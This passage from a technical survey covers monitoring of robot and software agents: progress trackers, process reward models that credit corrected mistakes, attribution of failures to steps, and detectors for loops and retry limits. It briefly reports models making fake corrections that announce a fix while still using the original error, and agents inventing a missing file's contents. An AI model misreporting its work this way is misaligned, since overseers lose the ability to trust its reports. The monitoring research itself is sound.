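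For example, suppose a stage lasts 100 frames and takes progress from 0.25 to 0.50, so α is 0.0025. An error begins after 40 frames, when progress is 0.35, and lasts 20 frames. The target falls to 0.30 during the error. It then has to reach 0.50 in the remaining 40 frames, so it rises by 0.005 per frame, twice the original rate.

The size of the fall depends on how long the error lasts and how fast the work was going, but not on how much damage the robot did, so Wang and colleagues call the targets a proxy. On run A, the rule would lower the target far too little. Progress rises by an average of 0.1875 per step up to step 4, so a one-step error would lower the target from 0.75 to about 0.56, but the share of passing tests drops to 0.25.

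VOC can penalise a tracker for correctly predicting a fall, so Wang and colleagues replaced it with the rank correlation between the estimates and these targets. The two measures are the same for error-free episodes, where the targets rise throughout.

#### Peak selection

The tracker REMORA divides the progress range from 0 to 1 into 201 possible values and gives each a probability. This helps when two stages of a task look alike. For example, a robot arm above an empty table might be about to start or might have just finished, so the probabilities have two peaks.

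The tracker still has to output one number. Suppose it gives a 55% chance to values around 0.30 and a 45% chance to values around 0.70. The mean is 0.48, which fits neither possibility. The median is about 0.30, but it jumps to 0.70 as soon as the second chance passes 50%. Peak selection instead takes the peak closest to the previous estimate:

estimate(t) = the peak z that minimises |z − estimate(t − 1)|

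If the previous estimate was 0.68, the tracker selects the peak at 0.70. If the robot then drops its object and only the peak at 0.30 remains, the estimate falls to 0.30. However, a tracker that has settled on the wrong peak will stay with it for as long as that peak remains.

Wang and colleagues compared peak selection with a median readout from the same model, and with SARM trained on the same falling targets. Curvature error measures how much the bends in a tracker's estimates differ from those in the target, so a jittery tracker has a high error.

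| Task | Tracker | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation with targets | Curvature error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | REMORA, peak selection | 0.0110 | 0.999 | 0.0042 |
| Parcels | REMORA, median | 0.0109 | 0.999 | 0.0039 |
| Parcels | SARM | 0.0177 | 0.988 | 0.0129 |
| Bottles | REMORA, peak selection | 0.0331 | 0.959 | 0.0057 |
| Bottles | REMORA, median | 0.0604 | 0.870 | 0.0070 |
| Bottles | SARM | 0.0347 | 0.978 | 0.0166 |

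Peak selection makes almost no difference on the parcels, where only one of 196 test episodes contains an error. On the bottles, where 25 of 120 episodes do, it cuts the error of the median readout by 45%. These results are consistent with peak selection helping mainly in episodes that contain errors.

REMORA's advantage over SARM on the bottles is much smaller. Its absolute error is about 5% lower and its estimates are much less jittery, but SARM has the better rank correlation, 0.978 against 0.959. This means SARM was better at putting the moments of an episode in the right order, which is what the new measure was meant to test.

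These scores are averages over whole episodes. In the bottle data, annotators marked 22,002 frames as errors, compared with 699,433 frames that have stage labels. Most of each score therefore comes from ordinary forward work, and a tracker could score well while following the falls poorly.

### Teaching a tracker with reversed video

Reversed video is the cheaper substitute for marked mistakes. Zhang, Luo and colleagues take a successful recording of T frames, stop it at a random frame i and play the last k frames backwards. The label for the forward part is t/T, and the label for the t-th reversed frame is

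(i − t) / T

With T = 100, i = 60 and k = 20, the label rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40. If a robot grasps a cup at frame 60, the reversed part looks as if the robot drops it.

Reversed clips made trackers better at judging real attempts. Without them, the rank correlation between the tracker's scores and the quality of the runs fell from 0.82 to 0.56. Chen and colleagues used the same technique in SARM and tested it on 36 attempts to fold a T-shirt, split equally between successes, partial successes and failures. SARM sorted 35 attempts correctly with reversed clips and 30 without them. On clean demonstrations, the two versions had almost the same error (0.009 with the clips and 0.008 without), so a test on demonstrations alone would not have revealed the difference.

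On a second task, unloading dishes, reversed clips helped the tracker recognise 11 of 12 failures, up from 8, but it recognised only 10 of 12 successes, down from 12. Overall, it still improved from 27 correct out of 36 to 30.

These tests concern how a run turned out. SARM counts a run as successful if its final progress estimate is above 0.8 and its average estimate over the last third of the run is above 0.6. A tracker can pass even if it doesn't notice a mistake when it happens, or misses one that the robot later repaired.

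Zhang, Luo and colleagues argue that physically implausible clips do no harm, because such scenes will never occur in use. They may be right, but reversed clips also leave out mistakes that will occur. In a reversed clip, the robot loses progress as fast as it gained it, by retracing the same path. A robot that spills a glass of water loses progress at a different speed and without retracing its path. The clip also ends during the reversal, so it never shows progress falling and then rising again.

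Hu and colleagues have a general vision-language model list the events in a recording, check each one against the frames and draw a progress curve, so they don't have to train a tracker. In one example, a robot has to turn on a stove and put a pot on it, but accidentally switches the stove off again. The curve falls when the stove goes off and rises later as the robot moves the pot into place. The method uses later frames to determine what happened earlier, so it only works on finished runs.

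### States that look the same

A tracker that reports current progress must identify the current state, and one observation may not be enough. Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe a robot that must press a button eight times. The scene looks the same after every press, and the tracker they tested gave nearly the same value each time.

No amount of training can teach a progress tracker that sees only the current frame to distinguish two moments that look identical. It must give both the same estimate, so if their true progress differs by δ, its average error over the two is at least δ/2. The same problem arises when a web agent has to submit the same form three times, because the empty form appears at 0, 1/3 and 2/3 of the task.

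Trackers can make large errors even when they have access to the whole history. Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested five trackers on 120 robot episodes, and their average errors ranged from 15.6 to 31.0 on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers supplied the one relevant fact at each point, such as how many presses the robot had completed, the average errors fell to between 3.4 and 6.7. ProgressCompass, which has other models supply that fact automatically, reduced one tracker's error from 25.4 to 9.3.

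The test also included videos that were cut short, so that the robot did less than the instruction required. This resembles run B, in which the agent stops early. On these videos, one tracker was off by 50.3 points and another by 32.7, compared with 7.3 for ProgressCompass. The test was small, since these videos were part of a set of only 15 altered cases.

### Detours that help

Current progress can also understate how well an agent is doing, because a fall in progress is sometimes part of a good plan. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent that has to log in before it can post a comment. To do so, it must leave the page with the comment box and open the login page.

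AgentPRM is a process reward model for agents. Such models often learn from labels that stop at the first error, but Xi and colleagues score each action by two other quantities. Promise, written Q(t), is the expected final reward after step t, which is simply the chance of success when the reward is 0 or 1. Progress is the change in promise:

progress(t) = Q(t) − Q(t − 1)

"Progress" here means the change in the agent's chance of success after a step, not the share of the task that is complete. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of success before it opens the login page and a 60% chance afterwards. Opening the page counts as progress of 0.10, although the agent is now further from the comment box and has written none of the comment. During training, the model learns to match both the chance of success, called "promise", and its changes.

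Xi and colleagues used the scores to choose between possible actions. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a small language model succeeded 76.0% of the time when AgentPRM guided a broad search, compared with 54.5% with a model that scored only the value of each step. Performance dropped when they removed the part of the training that concerns changes in promise. The scores therefore help an agent choose well, but the tests didn't measure whether they fall when an agent loses work.

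Promise is also a poor substitute for current progress because it depends on what this particular agent usually does next. At step 7 of runs A and B, an agent that nearly always repairs its mistakes would have high promise even with three of its four tests failing. Promise is useful for deciding whether to let the agent continue, but checking whether the program works now requires looking at the tests.

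Another way to allow for detours is to change the labels. *MOON* (2026), which studies robots that follow spoken-style directions through a building, labels a robot lost at a given moment only if it is more than two metres off the route then and at half or more of the later moments checked. The label ignores brief excursions because they mostly occur in runs that succeed. Labelling requires knowing what happened next, but the finished detector uses only what the robot has seen and done so far.

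### From robots to software agents

The problem with VOC is arithmetic, so it applies to coding agents just as it does to robots. Any tracker that people select for its agreement with step order will tend to miss lost work. Both kinds of agent also need trackers that use history.

Other findings apply less well to software. Much of the difficulty in robotics comes from judging a scene by camera, whereas a software monitor can often run the tests or query the database, and then it doesn't need to choose between peaks. Peak selection may still help when no such check is available, but its preference for small changes suits software less well because a single command can delete a day's work.

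Reversed recordings are even harder to transfer to software. A command log played backwards would show each result before the command that produced it, and no real agent leaves such a log. A better option is for a developer to restore an old version of a file on purpose and rerun the tests, which gives an exact label for the loss. An agent can then repair the damage, producing real examples of recovery.

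The software results above don't answer the central question. *AgentBoard* compared its progress rate with human ratings of 60 runs per task, but the rate can't fall. AgentPRM's estimates can fall, but its tests measured whether agents chose better actions. The share of passing checks in *ProCredit* falls whenever an agent breaks something, and it is the best starting point when a task has checks that a monitor can run.

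### A readout with three numbers

A progress tracker for agents should report current progress, the high-water mark and the gap between them:

gap(t) = h(t) − c(t)

| Point in the run | Current | High-water mark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs A and B, step 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Runs A and B, step 7 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Run A, step 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Run A, step 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
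| Run B, at the end | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Current progress determines whether the work is acceptable. The high-water mark indicates what the agent can achieve and whether an earlier version is worth restoring. A gap between the two in the middle of a run is no reason to stop the agent, since runs A and B have the same gap at step 7. But a gap at the end of a run is a reason to reject the result if the agent reports success.

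These figures require a count of passing tests after every step. A monitor that relies on the agent's own test runs records two passing tests at step 3 and one at step 6. It then reports a high-water mark of 0.50 and a gap of 0.25, half the real loss, because the agent never tested the version from step 4. The monitor can avoid this by running the tests itself on a copy of the files after each edit. If that is impractical, it should display the step at which it last measured progress, and correct the earlier figures when a later test run covers the same state, as at step 9 of run A.

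The monitor should also keep a list of which checks pass. In the earlier example, the agent gets tests 3 and 4 to pass but breaks tests 1 and 2, so the gap is zero even though the agent has lost two working features. Listing the checks that passed before and fail now shows that loss.

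## Scoring steps when later steps can correct earlier ones

Many tasks have no tests that a monitor can run after every step. A process reward model can still grade the steps by reading them, but its grades depend on the labels in its training data. Most of the early labels came from mathematics, and models trained on them learned little about what can happen after a mistake.

### Why early labels stopped at the first error

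*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) presented PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions to maths problems. People marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, and for nearly all of the data they stopped at the first negative step.

Labelling stopped at the first mistake partly to allow a fair comparison with outcome reward models, which learn only whether a whole solution is right. Under this rule, the step labels for a wrong solution add only the location of its first mistake. The rule also limited the labellers' work. Without an answer key, they already have to look for the first mistake to judge a solution, so marking it takes little extra effort.

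*AutoPRM* (2024) used a different convention, in which every step after the first significant error counts as incorrect. A significant error includes any step that puts the correct solution out of reach unless the solver revises it, but a later step that makes this revision is still labeled incorrect. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) took it as an axiom that if any step is incorrect, the final answer is wrong.

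Labels that stop at the first error leave out later corrections, whereas AutoPRM's labels may cover them but call them mistakes.

Yang and colleagues tested three existing process reward models on two sets of solutions with correct final answers. Solutions in the first set had no errors, while in the second the solver made a mistake and later corrected it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B judged 98% of the error-free solutions correctly and 88% of the self-corrected ones. Skywork-PRM-7B fell from 93% to 59%, and MathShepherd-PRM-7B from 79% to 27%.

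### Combining step scores

To compare whole solutions, a developer has to turn the step scores into one number. Suppose a model scores the five steps of a solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95. The third score is low because that step contains a slip, which the fourth step corrects. The table compares this solution with one whose scores are the same but reordered so that the slip comes last.

| Rule | Slip at step 3, then corrected | Slip at step 5, never corrected |
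|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Mean | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.20 |

The minimum, the product and the mean ignore order, so they can't distinguish a corrected slip from a final one.

Multiplying the step scores is right when every step has to be correct, as in a proof that must stand exactly as written. If each score is the chance that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the chance that all of them are correct. Multiplying also penalises length, since twenty steps that each score 0.95 have a product of only 0.36.

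The minimum step score is right when one bad step can do harm that no later step can repair, such as a payment to the wrong person. The last-step score is right for judging whether the work is sound now, provided that the model judges the last step in light of everything before it and the earlier error had no lasting effects. A model trained on AutoPRM's labels should give the last step of a corrected solution a low score, because those labels mark everything after an error as wrong.

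The mean is hard to justify for either purpose. If 49 steps score 0.95 and one disastrous step scores 0, the mean is still 0.93. Using the mean is nevertheless common. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses seven existing models for comparison, and five of them combined their scores this way.

Lightman and colleagues found little difference between using the product and the minimum of the step scores. When their model chose among 1,860 solutions to each problem, it chose correctly for 78.2% of problems using the product and 77.6% using the minimum. They didn't test the last-step score, the one that treats corrections differently.

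### Error propagation and error cessation

Yang and colleagues replaced the first-error convention with two rules for steps that follow a mistake:

- *Error propagation:* a step is incorrect if it builds on the mistake without correcting it or starting a new approach.
- *Error cessation:* a step is correct if it corrects the mistake or starts a new approach that is free of errors.

In an invented problem, twelve boxes should hold 15 pencils each, but 20 pencils are missing. How many pencils are there? In the table, 1 means correct and 0 means incorrect.

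| Step | Stop at first error | All later steps wrong | Propagation and cessation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The full number is 12 × 15. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. 12 × 15 = 170. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. 170 − 20 = 150. | – | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Check: 12 × 15 is 180, not 170. | – | 0 | 1 |
| 5. 180 − 20 = 160. | – | 0 | 1 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 applied the rules to each solution. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 96.3% of o1's judgements, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 1.7 million labelled examples and ranked candidate solutions by the score it gave their last step.

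On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the new model chose a correct solution from 64 candidates 81.6% of the time. The best of the five comparison models did so 77.8% of the time. On a separate test of individual steps, the new model had an F1 score of 0.828, compared with 0.768 for the next best.

Much of the benefit for choosing answers seems to come from having more labels. In a smaller comparison, Yang and colleagues trained one model with all the labels and another on the same solutions cut off at the first error. The model with full labels scored 79.2% on MATH500, and the one with cut-off labels scored 78.0%. When they added solutions to the cut-off set until the number of labels matched, the second model also reached 79.2%. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the model with full labels still led by 23.3% to 16.7%, a difference of two problems out of thirty. The comparison measured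 only how well each model chose answers, so it doesn't show how much the extra labels help a monitor recognise a correction.

### Labels from sample continuations

Monte Carlo estimation is a common way to label steps without human annotators. A language model continues the solution K times from step t, and a program checks the final answers. The label is either the share of successes or a simple yes or no:

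soft label(t) = successes / K

hard label(t) = 1 if at least one continuation succeeds, otherwise 0

A bad step can get credit under these labels if the model can recover from it. In the pencil problem, suppose three of eight continuations from step 2 correct the mistaken 170 and reach 160. The false step gets a soft label of 3/8 and a hard label of 1. Like the "promise" in AgentPRM, the soft label estimates the chance of success from that point, not whether the step was correct. It also depends on which model writes the continuations. Yang and colleagues labelled 1,000 solutions with two models, and the labels agreed on only 79% of the steps.

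Xie and colleagues corrected for this with reflection-aware labels. A language model reads each successful continuation and checks whether a later step explicitly corrects step t. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for step t, even though its final answer is right. In the example, all three successes from step 2 become failures and both labels fall to 0. Continuations from step 4 still count as successes because step 4 needs no correction.

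The correction raised the labels' F1 against human labels from PRM800K by 3.3 to 16.4 points, depending on the models involved. A process reward model trained on the corrected labels also got better at finding the first error in a solution, with average F1 on ProcessBench rising from 30.4 to 44.3. Also revising the labels that the trained model strongly disagreed with raised it to 57.4.

These tests show that the method removes undeserved credit from bad steps. They don't show that the model recognises good corrections, because ProcessBench only tests whether a model can find the first error. The gain in choosing answers was also modest. With both techniques, the model picked a correct answer from eight candidates 75.9% of the time, compared with 75.8% for a simple majority vote. The method can also miss a continuation that switches from 170 to 180, because no step explicitly corrects the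 mistake.

### Scoring only the reasoning still in force

Jia and colleagues propose changing the model's input rather than how people label it. They represent the reasoning as a graph whose nodes are premises and conclusions, with an arrow from each statement to those derived from it. When a step retracts a conclusion, the system deletes the corresponding nodes and arrows. It then writes out the remaining graph as a solution without backtracking and estimates the chance that this solution contains an error.

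If G(t) is the graph after step t and f is the estimated chance of an error, the change is

f(G(t)) − f(G(t − 1))

A negative change in the estimated chance of an error means the step improved the reasoning, and a positive change means it introduced an error or made one worse. After step 3 of the pencil problem, the graph contains 170 and 150. Step 4 removes both and adds 180, so the estimate should fall. A model trained only on solutions without self-correction could in principle score the resulting graph, because it no longer contains the retracted part.

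Jia and colleagues describe the method but did not test it. The method depends on correctly identifying what a step has retracted. For an agent, it also needs a separate record of actions, because retracting a belief doesn't undo the actions the agent took based on it.

### Corrections that change nothing

A system that deletes a conclusion whenever the model claims to correct it will sometimes delete a mistake that the model is still using. *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls this a fake correction, in which the wording changes but the later reasoning continues from the original error. In the pencil problem, step 4 might correct the product to 180 while step 5 still subtracts 20 from 170.

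Reasoning models often find one solution and then try others before answering. Jiang and colleagues gave one model, Qwen3-8B, maths and science problems, inserted prompts that pointed out an early error, and sorted its responses.

| Response | During the first solution | During later solutions |
|---|---|---|
| True correction | 67.1% | about 5% |
| Fake correction | 32.4% | 64.2% |
| Refusal to correct | 0.5% | 31.1% |

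These rates come from a small model responding to inserted prompts, so they may not apply to larger models or to unprompted corrections. They still show why a monitor shouldn't accept an announced correction without checking whether the next steps use it. Yang and colleagues' propagation rule handles the case correctly if the judge applies it carefully, because a step that subtracts from 170 still builds on the mistake.

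Trying another solution can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues tested five models on two sets of hard questions, leaving out cases where every solution was correct. Later solutions changed a wrong answer to a right one in 0.9% to 7.1% of the remaining cases, and a right answer to a wrong one in 13.0% to 21.2%.

### The earliest decisive error

After a run fails, developers want to know which step to blame. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that many later papers use. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, keep all earlier steps, and let the later actions be "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Call the result τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The mistake at step t is decisive if

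Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several mistakes are decisive, the earliest one gets the blame.

We can test this with run C, which is identical to run A through step 9. By then, the agent has undone its wrong edit from step 5, and three of the four tests pass again. At step 10, the agent makes a wrong edit to file D that makes every test fail. At step 11, it submits the program without testing it.

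The edit at step 10 caused the failure, but the definition selects step 5 because that step is decisive and comes earlier. The run would have succeeded if the agent had made a correct edit at step 5 and every later action had also been correct.

The same argument works for any task the agent could have completed. Success is still possible before the first mistake, so if the agent had got that step and every later step right, the run would have succeeded. Under a literal reading, the earliest decisive error is therefore always the first mistake, even if the agent fully repaired it.

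Keeping the later actions as recorded would give the right answer for run C. Correcting the edit at step 10 would save the run, but correcting the one at step 5 wouldn't, because step 10 would still break the program. The problem with this method is that the recorded undo at step 8 would remove the corrected edit from step 5. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CORRECT*, define the modified run by replacing a single step and don't specify what happens to the later ones. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still selects the earliest decisive error.

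Human annotators don't follow the definition literally. Zhang and colleagues told theirs to find the agent that made the most serious mistake and then choose one of its steps, so they could choose step 10. One of the automatic methods they tested reads the log step by step and stops at the first mistake it finds, so it would return step 5 if it recognised the error there. Their best method identified the annotated step in only 14.2% of cases. Some of the disagreement may arise because a method that follows the formula and a person who looks for the most serious mistake can choose different steps.

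### Following each error to the end of the run

Repaired errors are common in failed runs. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had annotators mark every local error in 50 failed runs and found 381, or more than seven per run. After setting aside the one critical error in each run, they traced what happened to the other 331:

| What happened to the error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
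| The agent repaired it | 205 | 61.9% |
| It persisted until the final outcome | 104 | 31.4% |
| It remained but had no effect | 22 | 6.6% |

TrajDebug, a diagnostic system, groups mistakes that concern the same fact or requirement, then classifies each group by whether the agent resolved the mistakes and whether they had a lasting effect.

| | No lasting effect | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | Clean resolution | Costly resolution |
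| Unresolved | Latent active | Manifest active |

A resolution is costly if it took more than half of the run, because the agent may then have too few steps left to finish. Only costly resolutions and manifest active errors remain candidates for blame, and a language model chooses among them. In run C, the edit at step 5 is a clean resolution and is excluded, so only the edit at step 10 remains.

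TrajDebug is better suited to backward moves than the literal definition, but its accuracy is still low. Across seven sets of failed runs, it found the annotated step 34.1% of the time on average, compared with 31.3% for the best language model that read the whole trace. On long coding runs, the figures were 24.4% and 17.4%. TrajDebug counts an error as resolved only if later steps explicitly return to it and the trace contains evidence of the change, so it may still attribute the failure to an error that the agent repaired without comment.

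### Measuring the chance of success after each step

Annotations of a decisive error rest on a judgement about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this by restarting coding agents from intermediate points of their own failed runs. The prefix value V(t) is the chance that the agent succeeds if it continues from step t with its remaining steps. The loss at step t is

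loss(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t)

A positive loss means the agent's chance of success fell, and a negative loss means it partly recovered. In a failed run, the losses add up to the agent's chance of success at the start.

Suppose the agent in run C starts with a 60% chance. The table gives invented values for the steps that change it.

| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Wrong edit to file C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
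| 8. Undo | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 10. Wrong edit to file D | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 11. Submission without testing | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The largest loss is at step 10, so this method blames the edit that actually ruined the run.

Shen and colleagues measured how the chance of success changed during 47 failed runs by an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B, using an average of 331 restarts per run. They then asked four language models, from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-6.1 Sol, to mark the first mistake in each run. The models gave 162 labels and answered "no mistake" 26 times. At 107 of the 162 labelled steps, the measured chance of success didn't drop. Only seven of the 188 answers named the step with the largest drop.

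The second result partly reflects how hard it is to find that step. In simulations, even the full set of restarts identified the exact step only 28% of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over many steps, so no single step accounted for most of the decline.

A labelled step can also be wrong even if the agent's chance of success doesn't drop after it. An agent that reliably repairs a certain kind of error will have nearly the same chance of success before and after making it. A label for whether a step was wrong is therefore a poor substitute for a label for whether it reduced the agent's chances, and vice versa.

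The difference matters when a monitor acts on the labels. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting the agent at a point chosen from the measured values would raise its success rate from 44% to 57%, but that restarting at the steps the models labelled would lower it by three to eight percentage points. The comparison favours the measured values because it assumes that a monitor using them never restarts a run that would have succeeded. In real restarts from the chosen points, however, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued.

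The analysis also makes a forward-only assumption, because Shen and colleagues reduce noise by locating the largest loss on a smoothed curve that can never rise. In run C, smoothing would merge the fall at step 5 with the rise at step 8 and hide both. Only two of the 47 measured curves contained a clear recovery, so the smoothing probably had little effect on the overall results. A monitor that needs to detect recoveries should use the unsmoothed values.

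### Errors in successful runs

Shen and colleagues also gave the models ten successful runs. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each marked a mistake in eight of them. These labels were wrong as predictions of failure, but some of the marked steps may have been real errors that the agent repaired or that did no harm.

Deep-research agents, which search for information and write an answer, also often make errors in successful runs. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 runs and divided each into spans, which are stretches of work with one local aim, such as checking a source. Language models proposed errors, and human experts checked them against the full trace. Of the runs that ended in a correct answer, 36.9% contained at least one span with an error.

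Wang and colleagues labelled a span as an error only if a mistaken or unsupported judgement affected the path to the answer, and they left out mistakes from which the agent recovered. A successful run can still contain such an error, for example when the agent accepts a claim without evidence and the claim turns out to be right. A monitor that treated every such error as a failure would reject more than a third of the successful runs, and probably more if it also counted recovered mistakes.

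A monitor can avoid this by keeping a record of each error instead of a permanent mark against the run. For run C, the record would look like this:

| Error | Began | Repaired | Evidence of repair | Still in force at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong edit to file C | Step 5 | Step 8 | Three tests pass at step 9 | No |
| Wrong edit to file D | Step 10 | – | – | Yes |

Someone studying how often the agent makes mistakes needs both rows, but deciding whether to accept the program requires only the errors that remain uncorrected.

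## Telling a useful retry from a loop

To tell whether a retrying agent is repairing something or is stuck, a monitor needs more than a list of uncorrected errors. It has to compare each attempt with earlier ones and work out why the last one failed. Only then can it decide how many more attempts to allow.

### Compare arguments, results and state

The simplest loop detectors look for repeated actions. A rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) turns each tool call and its arguments into a short code and reports a loop when the same code appears twice within a set number of steps. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a similar rule that checks the last 20 calls and catches a stuck agent within three repetitions. Its developers added the rule after seeing agents repeatedly try to read the same non-existent file.

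Run A shows the weakness of detecting loops by matching actions. The agent runs the same test command at steps 3, 6, 9 and 11, so a rule that allows only two identical calls raises an alarm at step 9, just as the agent is about to check its undo. But the program has changed before each of these tests, and the number of passing tests goes from two to one, then three, then four. Rerunning a test after an edit gives the agent new information, even though the command is the same.

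Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, add the result to the comparison. They give each step the signature

x(t) = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

where κ(aₜ) is the tool call with formatting differences removed and oₜ is what came back. Step t is part of a loop if an earlier step has the same signature. None of the tests in run A meets this definition, because their results all differ.

A repeated result doesn't always mean the agent is looping. Suppose the agent had also run the tests right after step 4 and seen three pass. The test at step 9 would then return the same result, and the rule would classify it as a loop, although the agent needed the test to confirm the undo. Comparing the files with all their earlier states wouldn't help, because the undo restored them exactly to their state after step 4. The monitor should check whether anything relevant has changed since the agent last took the same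 action. Here, the undo removed the wrong edit between steps 6 and 9, so the test was worth repeating.

That check misses an agent that makes an edit, undoes it and makes the same edit again, because the files change every time. To catch this, the monitor also has to count how often the agent takes the same action from the same state.

| Repeated action | Result | State since the last attempt | Judgement |
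|---|---|---|---|
| Test after an edit | Same or different | Changed | Useful check |
| Reading a missing file | Same | Unchanged | Loop |
| Edit, undo, same edit | Same | Changed, then restored | Loop |
| Asking whether a remote job has finished | Same | May change without the agent | Waiting, so limit the time |

The monitor should remove details that change on every run, such as the running time in a test report, before it compares results.

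Some monitors can't read the state directly. *CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer through its screen, flags repeated clicks near the same point and repeated scrolling or waiting. Scrolling through a long page would also trigger this rule, so the system then asks a language model whether the next action would continue a loop without progress. The question leaves out the rule's evidence to avoid biasing the answer.

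### How much harm loops do

Chen and colleagues measured loops on CodeGym, a benchmark whose tasks take many tool calls. On average across six models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. As with Graphectory's loop counts, harder tasks may explain part of this gap.

Chen and colleagues taught models to prefer the action that later broke a loop over the action that continued it. For the small model Qwen3-8B, this cut the share of runs with loops from 57.3% to 6.1% and the average length from 15 steps to fewer than five. Success rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%, so the small model's loops had mostly wasted time. For the larger Qwen3-32B, success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

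Agents loop more when their history no longer shows what they have done. Many agents replace older parts of their history with a summary to save space. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and 57.3% with summaries. When the record of its latest tool call was deleted, it repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was there. A monitor should therefore keep a list of attempts separate from the agent's history.

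Blocking exact repeats does little by itself. Chen and colleagues tried a blocker that refused a repeated call and returned the earlier result instead. The success rate stayed almost the same, at 25.3%, and in 71.3% of tasks the agent still proposed a call it had already made. Such a blocker would also do harm in run A by returning an outdated result, from before the undo, for the test at step 9.

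### Sort the fault, then set the limit

A true repetition can still be worthwhile if the cause of the failure may go away. The monitor should sort the fault into one of four classes before it counts attempts. The limits in the table are suggested starting points that developers should adjust to their tools.

| Fault | Example | What must change before the next attempt | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | A server times out | Time: wait longer after each failure | Three retries |
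| Permanent | A library doesn't support the installed version of Python | The approach | No retries |
| Not found | A file isn't at the given path | The name or location, after a search | One attempt per new location |
| Malformed | A request lacks a required field | The request, using the tool's format description | Two corrected requests |

If a request that changes something times out, the agent should check whether the change took effect before it tries again. Retries after a "not found" error need a firm limit because an agent that keeps failing to read a file may eventually invent its contents.

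Error messages are often ambiguous, and each failed retry makes it more likely that the fault is permanent. Suppose a share q of such errors are temporary, and a retry after a temporary error works with probability p. After n failed retries, the chance that the error is temporary is

q(1 − p)ⁿ / [q(1 − p)ⁿ + 1 − q]

With q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the first retry has a 40% chance of working. After three failed retries, the next has a 17% chance, and after five, it has less than a 6% chance. The same calculation with figures from an agent's logs would give a retry limit for each tool.

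*Sentry* (2026) also matches its response to the type of fault. When an action is malformed, the agent receives the required format and must return only a corrected action, which the system checks immediately. When the agent repeats itself or stops making progress, it receives advice instead, and the system waits before judging whether it has recovered. The delay is sensible because a better approach may take several steps to produce results.

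The monitor also has to recognise when different attempts amount to the same fix. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao et al., 2026) describes agents that reproduce and improve published AI research. These agents can get stuck reinstalling an incompatible package or switching between two wrong paths. The system reduces each error message to a standard form and stores it with the repairs already tried, so the agent can rule those repairs out. For known kinds of fault, it looks up a fixed repair procedure before allowing anything new.

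Li and colleagues are more generous with ambitious changes. If a major redesign doesn't beat the best score at first, the agent gets up to five more rounds to debug it before the system returns to the best earlier version. A limit like this lets an agent make things temporarily worse, which a rule that reacts to every setback would not allow.

Most agent software caps the total number of steps as a last resort. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, stops after 25 by default, according to *The cognitive companion* (2026). *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) argues that a loop is a problem only if no effective limit covers it. A cap guarantees that a run ends, but it doesn't distinguish useful steps from wasted ones. A cap of 25 would cut short many ordinary coding runs, which averaged between 16 and 75 steps in tests of the system described next.

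### LivePlan's ten signals

LivePlan, the monitor presented in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* in August 2026, applies fixed rules to coding agents. It builds on Graphectory's graph of actions and sequence of phases, but splits the search for a fault into navigation (finding the code) and reproduction (making the bug appear). It also adds the agent's reasoning to the graph. Its rules look for ten signals:

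| Signal | What the agent does | Blocks the action |
|---|---|---|
| Premature patching | Edits before locating the fault | Yes |
| Skipped patching | Finishes without a patch | Yes |
| Skipped validation | Submits a patch without checking it | Yes |
| Thought oscillation | Repeats the same reasoning without progress | Yes |
| Action oscillation | Repeats an action or a cycle of actions | Yes |
| Prolonged navigation | Spends many steps searching the code | No |
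| Prolonged reproduction | Spends many steps reproducing the bug | No |
| Prolonged patching | Makes many edits in a row | No |
| Prolonged validation | Spends many steps checking | No |
| Action revisit | Returns to an earlier action | No |

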